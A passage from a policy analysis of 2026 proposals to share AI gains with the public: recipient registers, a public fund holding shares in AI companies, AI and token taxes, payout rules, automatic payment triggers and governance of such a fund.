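| Register of recipients and payment system | Yes: cash, shares or unemployment benefits | Low, because other benefits can use the list | Little for the government, but people wait longer in a crisis | Build now |
| Records of AI sales, layoffs and wages | Yes: any AI tax or trigger | Low | Yes, because nobody can go back and collect them | Build now |
| Legal power to hold shares | Yes: any public fund | Low while the fund is empty | Yes, if the public loses bargaining power | Pass now |
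| Independent board | Yes: any public fund | Moderate | Yes, once there is money to fight over | Settle before the first deposit |
| Definition of a taxable AI company | No: AI taxes and levies only | High, because companies reorganise around it | Little | Leave open |
| Source of money | Broad taxes do, a token tax does not | Low for a tax rate, high for a levy on shares | Yes for taxes on gains, because owners sell | Use broad taxes first |
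| Payout rule | No | High once people rely on the money | Little | Leave the amount open |
| Trigger that starts payments | Yes | Low until it starts them | Yes, if the public loses bargaining power | Write now |

### Lists and records

A government has to know who people are and how to pay them, whether it ends up sending cash, shares or longer unemployment benefits. An accurate list of recipients is useful for existing benefits even if AI stalls. Hemel's warning about tax administration matters less here, because such a list does not help anyone seize assets.

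California has begun some of this work. On 21 May 2026, Governor Newsom signed an executive order that tells state agencies to create a single website where people can find every benefit they may qualify for. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), agencies will also explore universal basic capital, severance standards and worker ownership. Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) notes that the order sets up policy reviews and does not regulate AI directly. The order creates no fund and makes no payments. A payment system would also have to reach people who don't look for the website.

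The order also asks for better data: a dashboard of AI's effects on each sector, a report on early signs of disruption and, by 17 November, advice on updating the law that makes employers give notice of mass layoffs. Employers must give that notice 60 days ahead, so it can show trouble before unemployment rises. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has a bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, with proposals for measuring and forecasting AI's effect on jobs. Windfall Trust's *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* describes the proposals as apparently the most comprehensive so far.

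Senator Sanders's bill to take shares in AI companies, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would create another useful record. According to its summary, anyone who buys more than $25 million of AI products or services must report the purchase to the tax authorities. Sanders wants the reports to catch companies that evade his levy, but they would also show how much a token tax could raise. Congress could pass the reporting rule without the levy.

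### Public shares in AI companies

Sanders introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares instead of cash, on AI companies with at least $200 million a year in AI receipts. The tax would fall due 90 days after the law passed, or within 90 days of a company reaching the threshold. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that paying out 5 per cent a year could give everyone in America more than $1,000.

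Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each for 340 million people. The cash payments would therefore use up almost the whole payout and leave little for the health care, education and housing that Sanders also wants the fund to support.

Finding the cash would be difficult too. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), so they are unlikely to pay dividends soon. If a company pays none, the fund would have to sell 5 per cent of its holding every year, and its 50 per cent stake would shrink to about 30 per cent after ten years. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose article Sanders cited, propose that a public fund keep its shares and borrow against them, according to the Windfall Trust. The fund would then owe interest.

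Sanders told the Associated Press that the public would not lose money even if the AI boom collapsed (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). That is true of the Treasury, which would have paid nothing for the shares, but the yearly payment would fall to about $500 if the shares lost half their value.

Sam Altman's offer is a tenth as large. He has discussed giving the American government 5 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. OpenAI executives suggested that other developers could do the same, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no sign that any had agreed. That paper relies on the Financial Times' report of 2 July.

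Hill and Menke argue in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that a 5 per cent stake is far too small. They estimate that 5 per cent of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would be worth about $800 billion. If the Treasury sold a tenth of the shares each year while their price rose by 10 per cent a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over ten years, an average of $140 billion a year, and then have no shares left. The yearly amount would replace little more than 1 per cent of American workers' pay, which was almost $12 trillion in 2024, a figure Prospect cites in a similar objection.

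Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund. The Treasury would sell an extra $200 billion of bonds a month for ten years, $24 trillion in all, and buy funds that track the whole stock market. They expect the shares to be worth $45 trillion by then, leaving $21 trillion after the government repays the bonds, but this omits the interest on the bonds. On their own assumptions of a 10 per cent return on shares and 4.5 per cent on bonds, the shares would be worth about $40 trillion and the debt with interest about $30 trillion, leaving the fund about $10 trillion, or nothing if shares also earned only 4.5 per cent.

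A fund that held the whole market would solve one problem with the Sanders and Altman plans, because it would still gain if the profits went to businesses that use AI instead of those that make it. But it would miss gains that reach consumers as lower prices.

In October Anthropic pledged 5 per cent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approved (Associated Press' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). At the closing price on its first day of trading, the stake was worth about $87.5 billion, twice Altman's offer. Because Anthropic made the pledge before it listed, investors could allow for it in the price they paid.

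However, the Anthropic fund is a limited liability company within Anthropic, not a public body. Unlike an American foundation, it does not have to distribute at least 5 per cent of its endowment each year. Anthropic has not said who will choose the recipients. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told AP that the announcement was more an intention to act in future than "an act now".

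Congress could give a public fund the legal power to hold shares without deciding among these plans. The same fund could accept Altman's gift, buy shares on the market or receive the proceeds of a levy. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that the government can already tax in kind, because in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. But the shells gave Maryland no vote in the oyster business, so a levy on voting shares would go further than that case.

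An empty fund might frighten investors, who could reasonably wonder how the government planned to fill it. A law limiting the fund to donated or purchased shares would reduce that fear, though a later Congress could change the law.

### Defining an AI company

The Sanders bill shows how badly a definition can go wrong. A company with $199 million a year in AI sales would owe nothing, but at $200 million its owners would lose half the company. Unless reaching that threshold more than doubled the company's value, they would do better to turn customers away or split the company in two.

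The definition also covers data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) says that this would include Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX. To limit the public's share to AI, the bill would require such companies to separate their other businesses within 90 days. Amazon would have to decide quickly whether a warehouse full of robots was an AI business, and reversing a mistaken separation would be expensive.

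Narrower taxes have the same difficulty. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the American Action Forum, a policy group, asked what counts as one robot and how anyone would identify a single token (Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026)). A legislature that waits to define an AI company loses little beyond the revenue from the tax that depends on the definition, and it can meanwhile see how companies organise themselves.

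A tax on electricity avoids most of this trouble because data centres already have meters. Representative Andrea Salinas's August 2026 bill would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A data centre that used a full gigawatt all year would pay about $88 million. Salinas expects the fee to raise $1.76 billion a year, about $5 per American, for purposes such as housing, public lands and cleaning up hazardous waste. The fee would also apply to data centres that do no AI work. Congress could raise the rate or repeal the fee without reorganising any company, so a mistake would be easy to correct.

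### Where the money comes from

Weinberg's *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* argues for collecting money now and deciding later how to spend it. This would make it easier to start, because nobody yet knows what help displaced workers will need. That is sensible, but money with no set purpose attracts people who want to use it for their own goals. After Congress created Social Security in 1935, it planned to build up a large reserve from payroll taxes, but it largely gave up the plan within four years, according to an article by the Hoover Institution. Protecting the money would also require the board and spending limits that Weinberg's approach would leave until later.

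The hedge fund Bridgewater wants the government to use a token tax to buy shares in leading AI companies and give them directly to citizens. Its policy paper, which Bridgewater's *Artificial Intelligence* lists under 4 August 2026, calls for immediate action. Hedgeweek's *Bridgewater calls for AI tax and public ownership to spread benefits* reports that Bridgewater expects a 35 per cent tax to raise as much as $600 billion by 2030. If that is a yearly figure, taxed AI spending would have to reach about $1.7 trillion a year, roughly two and a half times what Americans now spend on building and running AI models.

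Since the government would pay the market price, AI companies' owners would not lose their shares. They could gain, because large purchases would push the price up. Owners would bear the tax only to the extent that it reduced profits, and customers would pay the rest. HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI "Token Tax"* (2026) cites critics who ask whether the purchases would amount to public support for the industry and whether anyone can meter AI use well enough to tax it.

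A token tax also raises costs for businesses that use AI. Suppose an accounting firm buys $1,000 of AI services. A 10 per cent token tax costs it $100, which it passes on to its clients, and those clients may pass it on again. Under a value-added tax, the firm would reclaim the $100 and charge the tax on its own bill. Business clients would reclaim it too, so only households would end up paying. In *Future tax policy* (Brookings, 2026), Korinek and Lockwood advise governments to tax AI services that people consume, not the AI that businesses use in production.

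Korinek and Lockwood also prefer a gradual transition, which is a reason to strengthen consumption taxes now. Countries with a value-added tax can check that it covers AI services sold from abroad. The United States has no national value-added tax, so it would have to register businesses and design refunds, and a recession is a bad time to start. This work would remain useful if AI stalled. In the second stage that Korinek and Lockwood describe, a government would still need to tax capital.

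In August, the economists Gordon and Patel argued in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* for taxing capital income more heavily in general, rather than adopting any of the special taxes proposed for AI. They argue that a tax on AI can't both raise a lot of money and substantially slow AI use. They add that a compute tax falls on the training that improves models, and that a windfall tax may take years to raise substantial revenue.

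Gordon and Patel draw on *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), which models several futures for the American budget. In all of them, AI left federal debt 39 to 49 per cent of GDP lower after thirty years than it would otherwise have been, but debt still rose to at least 126 per cent of GDP. The reduction was largest where workers lost their jobs to AI and the gains went to the rich. Gordon and Patel add that taxing those gains at ordinary rates would bring debt below its present level relative to GDP.

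Dynan and colleagues conclude that policies that work across different scenarios would be especially valuable. The Tax Foundation, an American research group that generally favours low and neutral taxes, takes a similar view. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu opposes taxes built for extreme scenarios but supports consumption-based taxation and unemployment insurance reform however AI develops.

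Ending subsidies would raise money without a new tax. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, more than forty times what Salinas's fee would raise. However, those breaks covered all of the companies' business, and some of the tax was only delayed. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, has drafted a plan to end federal tax incentives for data centres and tax their operators' receipts. Leddy also cites Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centres but would end their subsidies. He expects companies to build without them. The Tax Foundation objects that denying the full write-off only to data centres could push investment abroad.

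### How much to pay out

The payout rule determines how long a fund lasts. The Altman plan, as Hill describes it in The Fulcrum's *Can a Sovereign Wealth Fund Secure America's Future?*, is a "wasting trust" that sells everything over ten years. The table compares this plan with Sanders's 5 per cent payout, assuming $800 billion of shares, 10 per cent growth and 340 million people for both.

| | Sell a tenth of the shares each year | Pay out 5 per cent of the value each year |
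|---|---|---|
| First payment per person | $259 | $129 |
| Tenth payment per person | $610 | $192 |
| Total paid in ten years | $1.4 trillion | $0.54 trillion |
| Left after ten years | Nothing | $1.24 trillion |

The wasting trust suits a disruption that lasts a few years, while people retrain or retire, and the smaller payout suits a permanent fall in the value of human work. Nobody knows which is coming, so the law should leave the amount open for now. It can still limit withdrawals to a percentage of the fund's value, as Norway does, because a percentage, unlike a fixed sum, adjusts to good and bad years.

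### How a trigger works

A trigger is a rule that starts payments, without another vote, when a published number crosses a line. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of output in an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, roughly the size of America's. The law sets that share as the baseline. Payments begin when wages' share has been at least 3 percentage points below the baseline for four quarters in a row, and they distribute half of the shortfall equally among the public.

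Suppose the share falls by half a point each quarter while output stays level. It reaches 57 per cent in the sixth quarter, and the fourth low figure is for the ninth quarter, when the share is 55.5 per cent. If statisticians publish that figure in the tenth quarter, the first payments go out in the eleventh. Because the share has fallen 4.5 points, the payments come to $675 billion a year, or about $2,000 per person. An extra tax of about 5 per cent on capital income would pay for them, and the same trigger could start the tax.

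The number of low quarters the law requires determines how long people wait.

| Low quarters required | Payments begin | Wages lost before payments begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quarter 8 | $1.1 trillion |
| 2 | Quarter 9 | $1.4 trillion |
| 4 | Quarter 11 | $2.1 trillion |
| 8 | Quarter 15 | $3.9 trillion |

Even the fastest version is late, because the share has to fall a long way before it counts and the data take time to arrive. Layoff notices would give an earlier warning, but they leave out small employers and companies that simply stop hiring.

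A fast trigger is also more likely to give a false alarm. Profits usually recover before wages after a recession, so wages' share of income can dip for a year or two even without AI. In the United States it fell by several percentage points in the decade after 2000, long before today's AI, and a trigger like this one would probably have started payments. That would be a mistake if the payments were only for people who lost work to AI, but not if they were meant to share income that had moved from workers to owners for any reason.

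Growth can cause a false alarm too, since wages can hold up while their share of output falls, as Weinzierl noted. If output grew by 10 per cent and the share fell to 55.5 per cent, total wages would rise from $18 trillion to about $18.3 trillion. A government that wanted to pay only when workers were worse off would need a second condition, such as a fall in median pay after inflation.

Unemployment figures arrive sooner and are more familiar. A bill from Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would tie the rate of a token tax to the unemployment rate and spend the money on jobs in areas such as childcare and construction. If the tax rises with unemployment, it will go up in any recession, including one that AI did not cause, just as companies are losing customers. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work or accept lower pay.

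A badly chosen baseline can stop payments too soon, as American unemployment insurance shows. The federal Extended Benefits programme adds weeks of payments when a state's unemployment is high. Under a rule that some states use, unemployment has to be at least 6.5 per cent and also at least 10 per cent higher than in the same months of one of the previous two years. If unemployment goes from 5 to 9 per cent and stays there, the extra weeks end in the third year, because unemployment is no longer higher than in either of the previous two. Transformative AI could cause a permanent loss, so the trigger for payments needs a fixed baseline.

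Someone also has to define the measures that trigger aid. OpenAI's policy proposals include extra help that starts automatically when measures of job displacement pass a threshold, but *Policy Analysis*, a critical commentary, points out that OpenAI does not say who would define those measures. An independent statistics office is the obvious choice, because a government that controlled the figures could avoid paying by changing how it counted wages.

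The remaining danger is repeal. A trigger that has never started payments has no recipients to defend it, and owners can see the trigger approaching as the figures fall. The law can at least make repeal require a public vote in Congress by funding the payments permanently, as the law behind Social Security benefits does. Alaska's dividend shrank partly because legislators had to approve it every year, and the larger child benefit of 2021 ended because Congress did nothing.

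### Who controls the fund

Politicians may use a public fund's shareholder votes to reward allies or its money to cover a deficit. When Congress debated the Social Security reserves in the 1930s, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported the programme, feared that investing them in companies would give the federal government too much power. According to the Hoover Institution, the compromise allowed the reserves to be invested only in special government bonds.

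The seven commissioners of Sanders's fund would have far more power. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. They would vote the public's shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. These goals conflict. For example, a safety rule that lowered AI companies' value by a tenth would cost the fund $700 billion and cut each person's yearly payment by about $100.

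Companies can also influence the government. The Windfall Trust warns that a state with shares in AI laboratories has a reason to protect their profits and, if it has shares in only one, to favour that laboratory over its rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggests that Altman may want to win over Trump or secure government contracts.

Canada has handled the political side of this better than most countries. Its parliament created the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board in 1997 to invest workers' and employers' pension contributions, and the board now manages more than C$700 billion. Directors are chosen through an independent process, mainly for their expertise. The directors, not ministers, appoint the managers, set investment policy and decide pay. The law keeps the assets separate from the government's money, and changing it requires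 broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

The United States could copy everything except the last protection. The states have no say in ordinary federal laws, so a later Congress could rewrite the board's rules by passing one. A constitutional amendment would be safer but is very hard to pass. Even in Norway, where the fund has wide support, people still argue about which companies it should exclude.

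Other safeguards leave less to capture. A fund that holds the whole market gains less from favouring one AI company, and a fund with non-voting shares cannot tell companies what to do. Bridgewater's plan to give shares directly to citizens leaves politicians with little to control, although people could sell them. Sanders, Bearer-Friend and Polcz would object that the public needs votes to influence how companies develop AI. This is a disagreement about what the fund is for, and Congress should settle it before the fund owns anything.

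### What to take from the proposals of 2026

Federal bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse. Sponsors could then reintroduce the parts that fit other designs as separate bills.

| Proposal | Stage reached in 2026 | What it would fix too early | What a government could use now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's 50 per cent levy | Introduced in June | Definition of an AI company, size of the stake | Reports of large AI purchases |
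| Altman's 5 per cent stake | Under discussion in July | Choice of companies, ten-year sale | A legal body able to accept shares |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Idea published in April | Very little | Spreading investments across companies |
| Newsom's order | Signed in May | Nothing | Benefits website, early-warning data |
| Anthropic's 5 per cent pledge | Announced in October, subject to stockholders' approval | Company control of the fund | A pledge made before shares go on sale |
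| Bridgewater's token tax | Policy paper in August | Token tax, choice of companies | Direct accounts for citizens |
| Casar's token tax | Introduced in August | Token tax, new jobs agency | An automatic link to published data |
| Salinas's electricity fee | Introduced in August | Little, since Congress can easily repeal it | Metered records of data-centre power use |

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", so it commits OpenAI to very little. As their sponsors describe them, neither Sanders's bill nor Casar's sets up a register of recipients. Sanders would leave the method of payment to Congress.

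Anthropic can act without Congress. It has promised to publish more about how its fund will work, and it could also give the votes to an outside board and accept the 5 per cent minimum payout that applies to foundations. At the first-day closing value, that minimum would require the fund to give away about $4.4 billion a year.
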